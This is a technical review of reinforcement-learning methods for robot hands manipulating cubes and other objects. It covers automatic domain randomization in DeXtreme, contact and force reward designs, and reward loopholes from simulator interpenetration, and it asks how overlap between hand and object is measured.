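A skilled policy loses the equivalent of eight target bonuses when it drops the cube. Dactyl's explicit penalty equaled four, and its policy also lost the future rewards. A policy early in training loses much less. If the cube is already hanging off the palm and the hand can't recover it, dropping it even improves the score.

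The skilled hand should still be careful. If it can reach a target by a quick but risky move or by a safe one that takes a second longer, the same kind of estimate as for Dactyl suggests that it should choose the safe move when the quick one has a drop risk above about 4%, compared with about 2% for Dactyl. A secure grip is therefore still an advantage without the penalty, even if it is secure only because a finger has sunk into the cube.

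The fall distance could also allow some odd grips. It is almost four times the width of *DeXtreme*'s 6.5-centimetre cube, and Isaac Gym's code awards the target bonus for orientation alone. If the cube stuck to a fingertip 15 centimetres from its proper position, the policy would lose 1.5 in reward per step, but the cube would not count as dropped and the policy could still earn the bonus of 250. Neither paper reports a policy that did this.

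### How ADR chose the ranges

Isaac Gym's own Shadow Hand task took most of its random ranges from Dactyl but left out motor delays and backlash. For its best policies, *DeXtreme* used ADR, the method OpenAI had introduced for the Rubik's Cube. Each parameter has a range with a lower and an upper edge, and the training program moves each edge according to how well the policy does there:

1. In 60% of the simulated hands, the program draws every parameter at random from its current range.
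2. In the other 40%, about 6,550 of the 16,384 hands on a chip, it sets one parameter exactly to an edge of its range and draws the rest at random.
3. When one of these test episodes ends, the program adds the number of targets the hand reached in a row to a queue for that edge.
4. Once the queue holds 256 results, the program averages them. It moves the edge outward by a set step if the average is above 20, and inward if it is below 5. Otherwise the edge stays where it is.
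5. After moving an edge, the program empties its queue, because the old results no longer apply.

Suppose the lower limit of the cube's friction range is 0.3, and the hands tested at that limit reach an average of 22 targets. The limit then drops, and the policy trains on slipperier cubes. If the hands average only 12 targets at the new limit, the range stops widening until the policy improves.

Each of the eight chips ran its own copy of ADR with its own ranges, partly because ADR tests the edge of only one range at a time and doesn't show which combinations of parameters are hard. The researchers warned that the outcome can depend on the order in which the ranges widen, and that a policy may get better at handling one parameter at the expense of another.

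| Setting | Starting range | Range found by ADR |
|---|---|---|
| Friction of the hand | × 0.8 to 1.2 | × 0.54 to 1.58 |
| Friction of the cube | × 0.3 to 0.9 | × 0.01 to 1.60 |
| Joint stiffness | × 0.3 to 3.0 | × 0.3 to 3.52 |
| Joint damping | × 0.75 to 1.5 | × 0.43 to 1.6 |
| Motor effort | × 0.9 to 1.1 | × 0.9 to 2.49 |
| Delay before a command takes effect | none | up to 1.5 steps |
| Bounciness of hand and cube | + 0 to 0.4 | unchanged |
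| Mass of the cube | × 0.4 to 1.6 | unchanged |
| Size of the cube | × 0.95 to 1.05 | unchanged |

Joint stiffness is how strongly a motor pulls its joint towards the target angle, not how far a fingertip yields when it touches the cube. Bounciness is a contact property that Dactyl's designers had not varied, but it mainly changes how fast bodies separate after an impact. The ranges for mass and size stayed fixed because of limits in Isaac Gym's programming interface.

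#### Would wider ranges remove a shared contact error?

Wider randomization ranges alone would not remove the interpenetration exploit, because automatic domain randomization (ADR) changes the parameters of each simulation but not the contact rule. If that rule lets a finger hold a cube by sinking into it, a policy can use this hold throughout training.

Varying the parameters can still stop exploits that depend on an exact force from working. The same gap between a joint and its target produces almost twelve times as much torque at the top of ADR's joint stiffness range as at the bottom, as long as the motor stays below its torque limit.

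Training on slippery cubes could instead make interpenetration more useful to the policy, because a finger that has sunk into the cube's underside can carry it without friction. ADR would also respond to the policy's success on these cubes by making them even more slippery.

The lower limit of 0.01 for the cube's friction may be milder than it looks, because PhysX by default averages the friction of the two surfaces that touch. If the hand and cube start with the same friction, lowering only the cube's to 0.01 cuts the friction between them by about half, so the fingers have to press about twice as hard to hold it. The paper does not state whether the simulation used this default.

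A simulated or real hand can also hold a slippery cube by surrounding it with its fingers, without relying on a contact error. The researchers noticed that the ADR policies tended to cage the cube this way, which hid the letters on its faces from the cameras. They did not test whether low friction caused the caging.

ADR can also widen a range mainly towards the easy side. The upper edge for motor effort, which limits the torque, rose from 1.1 to 2.49, while the lower edge stayed at 0.9. If the program sampled this range evenly, the average torque limit was about 70% above its nominal value. The lower edge may have stayed at 0.9 because weaker motors made the task too hard, or because the researchers set a limit there. If ADR varied contact softness, and softer contact made false clamps easier, that range could also widen towards softer contact.

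To measure the total amount of randomization, *DeXtreme* averages the logarithm of the width of all D ranges:

npd = (1/D) Σ log(upper edge − lower edge).

The name stands for nats per dimension, and the best policies reached about −0.2. The researchers caution that the figure is only a rough guide, because ranges of equal width are not equally difficult for different parameters. The sum does not include contact rules that stay fixed.

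### Ninety trials on the robot

On the real hand, three ordinary cameras tracked the cube without markers. The researchers tested each set-up on three different days with ten trials a day. A trial continued until the hand dropped the cube or got stuck for 80 seconds, with no upper limit on the number of targets. In one set-up the hand also had to keep the cube within the tolerance for ten frames in a row. The table pools the three days:

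| Set-up | Trials | Average | Median | Best | Failures per attempted target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADR | 30 | 25.1 | 17 | 112 | 3.8% |
| ADR, holding each target | 30 | 18.9 | 15 | 45 | 5.0% |
| Hand-tuned ranges | 30 | 12.2 | 10 | 35 | 7.6% |

The best trial with hand-tuned ranges reached 35 targets, and eight of the 30 ADR trials beat it. Trials with the same ADR set-up ranged from 1 target to 112. With hand-tuned ranges, the cube sometimes stayed stuck in one position on the real hand. The ADR policies could work it free, and the researchers attributed this to those policies' more varied training.

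The requirement to hold the target was a check on the cameras, but it can also reveal one kind of contact exploit. A policy that used the push of depenetration to flick the cube past its target would succeed in the basic test but fail when it had to hold the cube there. In simulation, the average fell only from 38.4 to 33.3 targets with a hold of ten frames, and to 27.3 with 20. The researchers attributed the decline to the policy's memory, because they had not trained the policy to wait at a target. Most successes therefore didn't depend on a sudden jump through the target, though a false clamp would easily pass this check.

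The gap between simulation and robot was smaller with ADR. The average fell from 38.4 targets in simulation to 25.1 on the real hand with ADR, and from 35 to 12.2 with hand-tuned ranges. However, the two simulated averages may have been measured under different randomization ranges, and the same score is harder to reach under extreme friction and long delays than under mild conditions.

ADR was also only one of many improvements. The researchers' best single run rose from 10 targets in March 2022 to 43 in July, before they introduced ADR. Over those months they measured the cube's pose relative to the wrist, widened the ranges by hand, enlarged the networks, sometimes fed the policy a false cube pose, and added a random network that disturbed its commands. With ADR, the record rose to 70 and then 77, and it reached 112 after they also deepened the networks. None of the listed changes corrected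 the contact model, so a policy could improve greatly on the robot without that correction.

#### Comparison with OpenAI

OpenAI's trials ended at 50 targets, so the last row of the table counts every longer Nvidia trial as 50.

| Policy | Hand | Tracking | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018 | Shadow | Cameras | 15.2 | 11.5 |
| OpenAI, 2018 | Shadow | Markers | 18.8 | 13 |
| OpenAI, 2018, wrist locked | Shadow | Markers | 26.4 | 28.5 |
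| OpenAI, 2019, widest ADR ranges | Shadow | Markers | 32 | 42 |
| Nvidia, hand-tuned ranges | Allegro | Cameras | 12.2 | 10 |
| Nvidia, ADR | Allegro | Cameras | 21.4 | 17 |

Nvidia's ADR policy did better than OpenAI's camera-based policy from 2018 but worse than its best marker-based policy from 2019. We can't tell from these results whether PhysX or MuJoCo simulates contact better for training a policy, because the hands, wrists, tracking and target orientations all differed. OpenAI used only targets with a flat face on top, while *DeXtreme* allowed any orientation.

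Nvidia's hand was not in perfect condition either. A loose wire in the thumb affected most of the trials. For a time, grip tape left over from another project also kept the cube from sliding smoothly across the palm, and the fingers pushed at the cube aggressively when it stuck. The researchers removed the tape from the palm but left it on the sides of the fingers. The tape gave the real hand too much friction, while a policy that exploited excessive friction in simulation would be expected to fail for the opposite reason.

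### Real poses that overlapped in the simulator

When the researchers played recorded states of the real hand and cube back in the simulator with the physics switched on, the hand and cube sometimes overlapped. The overlap made it hard to calibrate the cube's physical parameters. The researchers thought this calibration could have improved the policy's performance on the robot.

Such a calibration would adjust friction and other values until the simulated cube moved like the real one. If the simulation starts with an overlap, the physics engine pushes the cube away whatever its friction, so the calibration would adjust friction to compensate for a jump that never happened on the robot.

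The researchers attributed the overlaps to errors in the cube's estimated pose, and their measurements make this plausible. On simulated test images, the average error was 5.3 degrees in rotation and 1.9, 4.1 and 6.9 millimetres along the three axes. A rotation of 5.3 degrees can move a corner of the cube by about 5 millimetres. Together, these errors could place the cube several millimetres inside a finger that was only touching it in reality. The researchers could not measure the error on the real hand because, without markers, they had no exact poses to compare against.

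These overlaps came from inaccurate camera measurements that the researchers loaded into the simulator, not from anything a policy had learned to do, so they are not evidence of a contact exploit. Because of them, the cube's friction remained uncalibrated, and the policy had to rely on wide random ranges instead.

### Policies that matched only in simulation

A random seed is the number that starts a program's sequence of random choices, so two training runs with the same settings but different seeds produce different policies. Seeds already made a difference in Isaac Gym's simulations, where the best of five runs took 2.5 hours of training to reach 37 targets in a row, compared with almost six hours on average.

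With *DeXtreme*, the differences appeared on the robot. Policies trained with the same random ranges but different seeds varied considerably on the real hand. The researchers suspected that there was a "null space" of policies that perform similarly in simulation but differently in reality. For two such policies π₁ and π₂,

J_sim(π₁) ≈ J_sim(π₂), but J_real(π₁) ≠ J_real(π₂).

A contact exploit would fit this description. One training run might produce an ordinary pinch and another a false clamp, and both would score the same in simulation. But the policies could just as well differ in how fast they move, how much they rely on the worn thumb, or how often their fingers block the cameras.

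Some of the variation may also be chance. The researchers gave no scores for individual seeds and said they had no rigorous experiments to support this observation. The ADR set-up they tested on three days averaged 27.8, 26.6 and 20.8 targets, with a 90% confidence interval of plus or minus 19 on the first day. With ten trials each, two equally good policies could easily get different average scores.

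Correcting the contact in simulation could help distinguish these explanations. If exploits cause the differences between seeds, the policies that do worst on the robot should also lose the most performance in simulation when the correction stops their fingers from sinking into the cube.

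## What happens when a policy is rewarded for touching or gripping?

Rewards for touching an object help a hand learn to grasp, but most are at least as high when a fingertip is inside the object as when it is on the surface. Rewarding a target grip force can narrow this loophole if the simulated force is realistic. None of the projects below reports a hand that learned to penetrate objects to increase its contact reward, so the loopholes in this section are inferred from the reward formulas unless a source reports them.

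### Why designers reward contact

A hand that moves at random almost never completes a grasp, so a policy rewarded only for success rarely receives any reward early in training. A small reward for approaching or touching the object gives the policy feedback before it can complete a grasp. Contact rewards can also favour steadier grips, such as a thumb opposing the fingers, and force rewards let a user set how hard the hand squeezes.

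Rewards for touching or gripping are rare in object turning. Of the 21 methods that Abuelsamen compared, only four have a contact or force term, and one of those is a penalty for letting the object touch the table. The other three concern the hand's own contact. AnyRotate scores good and bad fingertip contacts, a second method rewards forces that stay well within the friction limits, and a third rewards the hand for matching a commanded grip force.

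### Rewards for coming close

Qin, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *DexPoint*, trained an Allegro Hand on a robot arm to grasp bottles and cans. For approaching the object, the hand earns

r_reach = Σ 1/(ε + dᵢ),

where dᵢ is the distance from fingertip i to the object's position and ε keeps the reward finite. The released code sets ε to 0.06, according to Abuelsamen. Qin and colleagues warn that with this reward alone, the hand may touch the object with its back and get stuck there.

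An object's position in a simulator is usually a point near its centre, so a reward for being close to that point keeps rising as a fingertip sinks into the object. In a cube 6 centimetres wide, the faces are 3 centimetres from the centre. A fingertip on a face gets a reward of 1/0.09 ≈ 11.1, and one that is 3 millimetres inside gets 1/0.087 ≈ 11.5.

Yin, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Rotating without Seeing*, trained an Allegro Hand to turn objects by touch alone and included a similar bonus. For each fingertip it is

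0.1/(0.02 + 4dᵢ), up to a maximum of 1,

averaged over the four fingertips and multiplied by a weight of 0.1. The bonus stops rising 2 centimetres from the object's position, which in the 6-centimetre cube is 1 centimetre below the surface. But the incentive is tiny. If all four fingertips sink in by 3 millimetres, the policy gains about 0.007 per step, while turning the object can earn up to 3.14.

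Basing the reward on the distance to a point on the surface removes this incentive. Abuelsamen cites two papers on two-handed manipulation that use the reward Σ 1/(1 + αd), where d is the distance to a chosen contact point. The reward is highest at that point, and a fingertip 3 millimetres too deep earns the same as one 3 millimetres short.

*Universal Dexterous Functional Grasping via Demonstration-Editing Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) trains a policy to adapt one recorded grasp to new objects. The policy earns an all-or-nothing bonus if the hand comes close enough to a chosen point at any time, even if the grasp then fails. This bonus guides early exploration. A second reward, for accuracy, requires a successful grasp, so a hand that only passes near the point earns just part of the total.

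### Rewards for fingers in contact

Qin and colleagues also reward contact itself:

r_contact = 1 if the thumb and at least one other finger touch the object, otherwise 0.

One method multiplies the reward for lifting by a contact term, r_contact, so the hand earns nothing for lifting the object unless the thumb and another finger touch it. The paper reports that the contact reward made training much more efficient and stable. The policy takes no contact signal as input, so the real robot needs no touch sensors.

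Multiplying the two rewards also makes false contact more valuable. If the fingertips overlap the object and the overlap holds it up, the policy earns both the contact reward and the lifting reward.

The lifting reward had a loophole unrelated to overlap. The corresponding author told Abuelsamen that the released code includes a bonus for lifting an object by 2 centimetres, added to stop the policy from exploiting objects whose models have no flat base. Such an object can probably gain a little height by tipping over.

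#### A light touch and a deep one

In the earlier MuJoCo example, a finger pressing with 1 newton sinks 0.2 millimetres into the 100-gram cube. That force from each finger is about enough to hold the cube at a friction coefficient of 0.5. Pressing 3 millimetres deep takes 15 newtons.

In PhysX, if the engine removes overlap slowly, a fingertip can stay 3 millimetres deep for several steps while pressing with only 1 newton.

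The table compares four possible rewards for one fingertip at one step:

- **Yes or no:** 1 for any contact.
- **Force target:** exp(−(F − 1)²/(2 × 0.5²)) during contact, where F is the force in newtons.
- **Torque penalty:** 1 for contact, minus the joint torque in newton-metres. The joint is 5 centimetres from the fingertip.
- **Overlap penalty:** 1 for contact, minus the depth in millimetres, but never less than 0.

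| Fingertip | Yes or no | Force target | Torque penalty | Overlap penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just above the surface | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Light touch (1 N, 0.2 mm) | 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.8 |
| Hard press (15 N, 3 mm) | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Lingering overlap (1 N, 3 mm) | 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 0 |

The yes-or-no reward is the same for all three contacts. The force target and the torque penalty both lower the reward for the hard press, but they give the lingering overlap the same reward as the light touch because neither depends on overlap depth. Only the overlap penalty leaves the lingering overlap with no reward.

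In an engine with soft contact, however, an overlap penalty also reduces the reward for proper grips. If the friction coefficient is only 0.1, each finger must press with 5 newtons to hold the cube, which makes it sink in by 1 millimetre. The reward then falls to zero, so the policy gets no more for holding the cube properly than for staying away from it.

Abuelsamen notes that Nvidia's released code for assembly tasks already contains an overlap penalty, which reduces the reward as the overlap approaches a millimetre in depth. Parts that slide together don't have to squeeze each other, so the penalty is less likely to conflict with the task in assembly than in grasping. Abuelsamen also advises against judging a policy by a measure it was trained on, because the policy may have learned to score well without having the property the measure is meant to capture.

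### When the hand learns to stay away

If the penalty is strong enough, the policy gets more reward by not touching the object. In the example, multiplying the torque penalty by 20 reduces the reward for the light touch to zero. With any stronger penalty, the reward is highest when the fingertip stays just above the surface.

A policy can learn to avoid contact even if the reward for a successful grasp would outweigh the penalties, because it encounters the penalties first. *Learning Gentle Object Manipulation with Curiosity-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) penalizes hard impacts measured by force sensors on the robot. When the researchers simply added this penalty to a task reward that the policies rarely earned at first, the policies reliably learned to touch nothing. For example, if each early touch incurs a penalty of 0.1 and the hand touches the object 500 times before its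 first success, the penalties total 50 before the policy earns any task reward.

A policy rewarded for copying recorded motion can also score best by avoiding the object, because touching the object can push it off its recorded path and lower the reward. Abuelsamen describes how PhysHOI, which trains simulated bodies to imitate people handling objects, addresses this by adding a reward for making the right contacts. In RotateIt, a project on turning objects, the policy learned only to hold the object still when a rotation penalty was applied from the start, so the designers raised the penalty gradually from zero.

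The torque penalty that Yin and colleagues used is too weak to make the hand avoid the object. Its weight is 0.0003, so a combined joint torque of 2 newton-metres lowers the reward by 0.0006 per step. A penalty this small also does little to stop the hand from squeezing too hard.

### Rewards for a chosen force

*Closing the Reality Gap* gives the fullest description of a force reward. Its grasping policy controls a five-fingered hand with 12 motors and receives a force command between 0 and 1. The command sets a target force, and each finger except the thumb earns

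R = exp(−(F − F_target)²/(2σ²)),

with σ = 0.10, provided it touches the object and F is between 0.01 and 200. A second reward has the same form for joint torque, with a valid range of 0.01 to 1.1. The paper prints no weights for the two rewards. It presumably rescales the forces first, since a finger that missed its target by a single unit would otherwise earn exp(−50), practically nothing.

The thumb gets its full reward for any force in the valid range, because it opposes the other fingers and needs more freedom. On its own, this reward has the same loophole as a yes-or-no contact reward, since a thumb that barely touches the object gets as much as one that presses hard. In a steady grip, though, the thumb usually has to balance the other fingers, whose rewards do depend on force.

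#### Force computed from overlap

The simulated touch sensors in *Closing the Reality Gap* use overlap as their signal. Each fingertip has 120 virtual sensors, and a sensor registers contact when it is inside the object. The force on the fingertip is

F = k Σ dⱼ,

where dⱼ is the depth of sensor j and k is a stiffness. The paper uses the same symbol for this force and the one in the reward, so the reward for a chosen force appears to be a reward for a chosen total depth.

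This overlap represents the compression of the rubber fingertip. The researchers compared the formula with the rubber's stress-strain curve, which is nearly straight at ordinary grip forces. A policy that sinks a fingertip into the object by a realistic amount is therefore not exploiting an error.

The formula is less reliable for thin objects because it measures depth as the distance to the nearest surface. In a cup wall 2 millimetres thick, the measured depth can never exceed 1 millimetre. If the finger pushes the sensor past the middle of the wall, the far side becomes the nearest surface and the reading falls. A finger could then pass through the wall while the simulated sensor showed a gentle grip.

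The sensor readings also depend on the contact model. With rigid contacts, a harder grip doesn't necessarily produce more overlap, so the sensors might mostly measure how well the solver has converged. The paper doesn't give its contact settings, but it shows simulated touch forces close to the real ones while the hand turns an object, which suggests that the readings were realistic in that task.

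Some simulated touch sensors register contact only when they overlap the object. In one design that Abuelsamen describes, the sensor registers contact once the penetration depth exceeds 0.5 millimetres and stops once it falls below 0.2 millimetres. A hand rewarded for this signal would have to penetrate the object to earn the reward.

#### Matching torque to motor current

The real hand measures the current in its motors but has no torque sensors at its joints. The researchers behind *Closing the Reality Gap* matched the two in four steps:

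1. They applied a range of forces to each real fingertip and recorded the motor current and the force on the touch sensors.
2. They did the same in simulation and recorded the joint torque and the contact force.
3. They fitted a straight line to each set of data, F_real ≈ αI and F_sim ≈ βτ, where I is the current and τ the torque.
4. They divided the current and the torque by their largest recorded values, so that both ran from 0 to 1.

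On the robot, the policy receives I/I_max in place of the τ/τ_max it received in training. Both are fractions of a maximum, so the same reading can correspond to different forces. If the largest force was 30 newtons in simulation and 20 on the robot, a reading of one half would mean 15 newtons in training and 10 on the robot. The calibration also comes from slow pressing, while a moving motor needs some current to overcome friction and accelerate the finger.

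The simulated motors also had realistic limits. Their maximum torque fell with speed, reaching zero at top speed, and the researchers randomized the motors' strength and backlash. These limits make it harder for a policy to rely on a grip that the real motors can't supply.

#### What the force rewards achieved

The researchers trained grasping policies with both rewards together and with each alone. The ranges below show how contact force and joint torque varied with the command. The paper gives no units for these values.

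| Rewards | Contact force | Joint torque |
|---|---|---|
| Force and torque | 44.5 to 93.9 | 1.09 to 1.52 |
| Force only | 37.3 to 70.0 | 0.69 to 0.75 |
| Torque only | 38.5 to 47.1 | 0.85 to 1.02 |

With the torque reward alone, the command barely changed the grip. *Closing the Reality Gap* suggests that the policy learned to tense its joints without transmitting the force to the fingertips. If so, it exploited a loophole in the torque reward rather than a contact error. Adding the force reward made the fingertips respond much more strongly.

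On the real hand, the grasping policy gripped harder when the command increased, and it held irregular objects it had not seen in training. The paper shows these results in pictures and gives no success rates, so it is unclear how often the grasps failed or whether the force rewards made them more secure.

### Turning objects without a contact reward

For its cube-turning policy, *Closing the Reality Gap* uses no reward for touch or force. The policy earns

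1/(|d_rot| + ε) × 1/(1 + exp(400(d_pos − 0.05)))

per step, where d_rot is the remaining angle and d_pos is the cube's distance in metres from its proper position. It also receives a bonus of 250 for each quarter turn and a small penalty for abrupt commands.

The second factor works like a drop penalty, falling from about 0.98 at 4 centimetres to 0.5 at 5 and 0.02 at 6. The researchers multiplied the two factors because a separate distance penalty had taught the policy to hold the cube still. The bonus also requires the cube to be within 5 centimetres, so a cube stuck to a fingertip far from the palm would earn almost nothing. *DeXtreme*'s reward lacks this safeguard.

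The policy does receive touch as an input, and this made a large difference on the real hand. The table shows how many quarter turns the hand completed in a row, with ten trials for each set of inputs:

| Touch inputs | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Force, and contact position weighted by force | 25.1 | 22 |
| Contact position weighted by force | 13.2 | 13.5 |
| Force, and unweighted contact position | 12.2 | 12 |
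| Unweighted contact position | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| None | 1.1 | 1 |

These results support giving a policy touch inputs, but not rewarding it for contact. Details unrelated to contact also mattered. Switching the cube's orientation to quaternions, a different numerical representation, while keeping all the touch inputs lowered the average from 25.1 to 2.9.

Yin and colleagues got a different result for force. Their hand has 16 cheap touch sensors, and the policy receives only whether each one is pressed. In simulation, any force above 0.01 newtons counts as contact. On ten real objects, this policy averaged 3.0 full turns in 30 seconds, compared with 1.5 for a policy that received continuous forces and 0.3 for one without touch. They suspected that the simulated forces differed too much from the real ones. *Closing the Reality Gap* may have had better results for force because its simulated and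 real sensors matched more closely.

A yes-or-no contact signal keeps errors in the simulated force out of the policy's observations when it is used as an input, but when it is used as a reward, it doesn't show the designer whether the hand is overlapping the object.

#### HORA and a noisy rotation reward

HORA, a 2022 project by Haozhi Qi and colleagues, trains a policy to rotate objects with the fingertips and does not reward contact. The reward for rotation is the object's angular velocity about the chosen axis, as computed by the simulator. The policy estimates an object's properties from the recent movements of the finger joints.

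When Yin and colleagues tried this reward for objects that slide and roll on the palm, the simulator's angular velocity was very noisy. The policies often learned undesirable motions, such as making the object vibrate around one pose. This resembles a contact exploit, but they didn't trace the noise to contact. They changed the reward to measure how far the object had turned since the previous step, which produced steady rotation.

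Their new reward counts at most 0.157 radians of rotation per 0.1-second step, in either direction. This limits the gain from a sudden push by the physics engine. If depenetration turned the object by 0.4 radians in one step, the policy would receive less than half the reward it would get for the same turn spread evenly over four steps.

The limit also caps the penalty for turning the object backward, which leaves a loophole. A policy could turn the object forward by 0.4 radians over four steps and let it snap back in one. The forward turn would count in full, but the return would subtract only 0.157, so the policy would gain 0.243 without any lasting rotation. The paper reports no such behaviour, and its policies did turn real objects.

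### Published rewards and released code

A reward formula in a paper is not always the one in the released code. Abuelsamen compared the two and found that they contradicted each other in eight of 63 papers with readable code. Several differences concern contact or dropping, including some that Abuelsamen did not count among the eight:

| System | In the paper | In the released code |
|---|---|---|
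| PenSpin, which spins a pen in the hand | Random pushes on the object, with a probability of 0.25 | Push force set to zero |
| *D-Grasp* | One contact weight of 1.0 | Separate weights of 1.0 for contact, 2.0 for impulse and 1.0 for falling |
| *Visual Dexterity* | Object counts as dropped at 0.15 m | 0.15 m in one configuration and 0.24 m in another |
| DexPBT, which trains groups of policies together | No fall penalty | A fall penalty with a weight of zero |

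The difference in DexPBT has no effect because the penalty's weight is zero. The difference in PenSpin could matter more, because a policy trained without random pushes could rely on a looser grip. In *Visual Dexterity*, the longer distance would let an object drift 9 centimetres further before the episode ended.

A mismatch between a paper and its code doesn't show that the paper's results are wrong, because researchers often tidy or update code after publication, and the default settings may not be the ones they used. *D-Grasp*'s code, for example, is openly a later version. *DeXtreme*'s published weight for changes in target angle is 0.25, but in the code it is 0.2 in the ADR configuration and 0.01 in the hand-tuned one.

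Abuelsamen wrote to researchers whose papers and released code contradicted each other, and the replies differed on which of the two matched the reward actually used. PianoMime trains robot hands to play the piano. Its first author confirmed that the released code had produced the results and that the paper's description of the reward might be imprecise. DexPoint's corresponding author said that the released distance reward was a later revision and that the reported results came from an earlier formula based on plain distance.

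## How deep do trained hands sink into objects, and who measures it?

Almost nobody has published how deep a trained robot hand sinks into the object it holds. Researchers have published overlap for recorded human grasps, for robot poses computed in advance and, in one case, for a single moment in a trained policy's motion. But Abuelsamen found no paper that measured it in the physics simulation the policy ran in. A simulated success rate therefore usually comes without evidence that the fingers stayed outside the object.

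### Measures that can disagree

Maximum depth is the distance from the hand's deepest point inside the object to the nearest part of the object's surface. Intersection volume is the space that the hand and the object both occupy. The share of time in overlap is the fraction of recorded frames with any overlap, or with overlap deeper than a set limit.

Take a round fingertip of radius R = 10 millimetres that presses on the flat face of a cube. At depth h, the overlap is a cap of the sphere with volume

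V = πh²(3R − h)/3.

The volume is 0.03 cubic centimetres at a depth of 1 millimetre and 0.90 at 6 millimetres. The table compares four ways the finger could touch the cube during 100 frames:

| Contact | Maximum depth | Largest volume | Frames in overlap | Frames deeper than 2 mm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light touch, 1 mm deep throughout | 1 mm | 0.03 cm³ | 100% | 0% |
| Finger lying flat, 1 mm deep over 6 cm² throughout | 1 mm | 0.60 cm³ | 100% | 0% |
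| Brief stab, 6 mm deep for two frames | 6 mm | 0.90 cm³ | 2% | 2% |
| Sustained hold, 3 mm deep for half the time | 3 mm | 0.25 cm³ | 50% | 50% |

The sustained hold looks most like a false clamp, but it ranks highest only in the last column. The stab has the greatest depth and volume, although it may be a collision lasting a few hundredths of a second.

Averages can also mislead, because they depend on which frames are counted. The stab's average depth is 0.12 millimetres over all frames but 6 millimetres over the frames with overlap. Abuelsamen notes that GRAB, a dataset of recorded human grasps, gives an average penetration without fully defining it.

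A published example of such a disagreement comes from *DexWeave* (2026), which converts human motion into motion for a humanoid robot with dexterous hands (retargeting). In one of its results, only 0.1% of frames had a collision, but the deepest overlap was 1.26 centimetres.

Low overlap can also mean that the hand missed the object. One older method that *DexWeave* tested left the thumb and index finger about 21 centimetres from where they should have been. Correcting the arm and wrist reduced this error to 1.7 centimetres, but the share of colliding frames rose from 18.3% to 21.2%.

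### What the survey found

Abuelsamen distinguishes between a reference and a rollout. A reference is a pose or motion prepared in advance, such as a retargeted human grasp, and a rollout is the motion a trained policy produces. Abuelsamen found that the papers in the survey that handle overlap at all measured it on references or outside the physics of the rollout.

To check this, Abuelsamen reread a random 25 of the 85 papers recorded as not addressing overlap, along with any released code. None measured overlap in the method's own rollouts. Statistically, up to eight of the 85 papers could still contain such a measurement. The original search also missed the most relevant paper, *D-Grasp*, which Abuelsamen added three weeks later. A measurement may therefore exist, but measuring overlap is clearly not common practice.

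Some researchers don't measure interpenetration because they assume the simulator prevents it. Abuelsamen says that ArtiGrasp, a project on two-handed grasping, omitted the measure for this reason.

#### One frame in *D-Grasp*

*D-Grasp* trained its policy with simplified shapes, such as a cylinder for a soup can and coarser meshes for complicated objects, which made training about ten times faster. The paper reports zero interpenetration in this simulation. A true zero would be surprising in an engine that works in fixed time steps, so the actual overlap may have been too small to register.

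The published average of 1.77 cubic centimetres on test grasps comes from a separate calculation that involved no physics. The researchers took the pose at the end of the grasping phase, substituted the original hand mesh and a detailed object mesh, and computed the volume of the hand inside the object. The measurement doesn't cover the five-second grasp test that followed, when a false hold would have mattered most.

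The volume alone doesn't show how deep any finger went. An overlap of 1.77 cubic centimetres could be 1.2 millimetres deep across 15 square centimetres of the hand, or about 9 millimetres deep at a single round fingertip.

#### The references in *DexTrack*

*DexTrack* (Liu, 2025) presents a controller that makes a robot hand follow human motions with many objects. According to Abuelsamen, the paper defines a maximum penetration depth but applies it only to the reference motions. It then counts the controller's tolerance of reference motions with severe penetration as a sign of robustness.

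The controller may have tolerated the bad reference by finding a valid grip or by reproducing some of the overlap. Depth measured on the references can't show which it did.

Other retargeting projects measure depth before a policy runs. *C2Dex* (2026) reduced the maximum depth on one dataset to 3.99 millimetres, compared with 22.92 for the best earlier method. *TopoRetarget* (2026) measured depth on 25 recorded grasps, leaving out a mug, a pair of scissors and a teapot because no method handled their deep hollows reliably. It also trained a separate policy on each method's references. According to Abuelsamen, the policies trained on its own references succeeded on 87.5% of the pen-spinning motions, compared with 46.9% for the best alternative. It did not measure overlap again after training. The method also aimed to place contacts more accurately, so the higher success rate can't be credited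 to lower overlap alone.

Overlap in a reference is a poor predictor of overlap in the rollout. In *D-Grasp*, the recorded grasps had 2.5 times as much overlap as those produced by the policy trained on them.

#### The 1.5-millimetre limit in BimanGrasp

*Bimanual Grasp Synthesis for Dexterous Robot Hands* (Shao and Xiao, 2024) describes BimanGrasp, a program that computes poses for two Shadow Hands around a large object. A pose passes if the object stays in the hands for two seconds in each of six simulated trials, with gravity pulling in different directions, and if the total penetration is at most 1.5 millimetres. The total covers overlap between hand and object, between the two hands, and between parts of the same hand.

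The penetration limit rejects poses that hold the object only by deep overlap, but it applies to computed poses, not to a policy. Shao and Xiao call penetration the main cause of failed grasps, but the objects didn't necessarily fall, since a pose over the limit fails by definition.

A later project, *BiDexGrasp* (2026), compared its two-handed grasps with BimanGrasp's. Abuelsamen reports that when *BiDexGrasp* tested BimanGrasp in MuJoCo with less friction, the success rate was half the original 54% and the overlap was more than a centimetre deep. Abuelsamen describes these as the same grasps, but *BiDexGrasp* took its objects from different collections than Shao and Xiao did. A 1.5-millimetre limit should also have excluded such deep overlap. Either the comparison included grasps that had never passed the limit, or the two projects measured depth differently.

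### Why the solver can miss visible overlap

A solver computes penetration depth only between collision shapes, so it can find no penetration where the more detailed rendered shapes intersect. *DeVI* (2026), which trains simulated humanoids to imitate generated videos, attributes overlap to this mismatch and to the limit on solver iterations.

Suppose a modeller replaces a round bottle 66 millimetres wide with a twelve-sided one whose corners lie on the original surface. The middle of each flat side then lies

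33 × (1 − cos 15°) ≈ 1.1 millimetres

inside the original bottle. A finger that rests exactly on a flat side has a depth of zero according to the solver and 1.1 millimetres on the detailed mesh.

The difference can be much larger if the engine skips a pair of shapes, because it then computes neither a contact nor a depth. Abuelsamen points out that the released code of the piano-playing project PianoMime has a setting that turns off collisions between the two hands. With that setting, one hand could pass through the other without the solver detecting any overlap.

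Overlap between detailed meshes shows where a real finger could not be, but the simulator never used those meshes to compute forces, so the 1.1 millimetres of overlap in the bottle example produced no force. To find out whether overlap affected the motion, a researcher also needs the depth between the collision shapes.

### Why the reward should use a different measure

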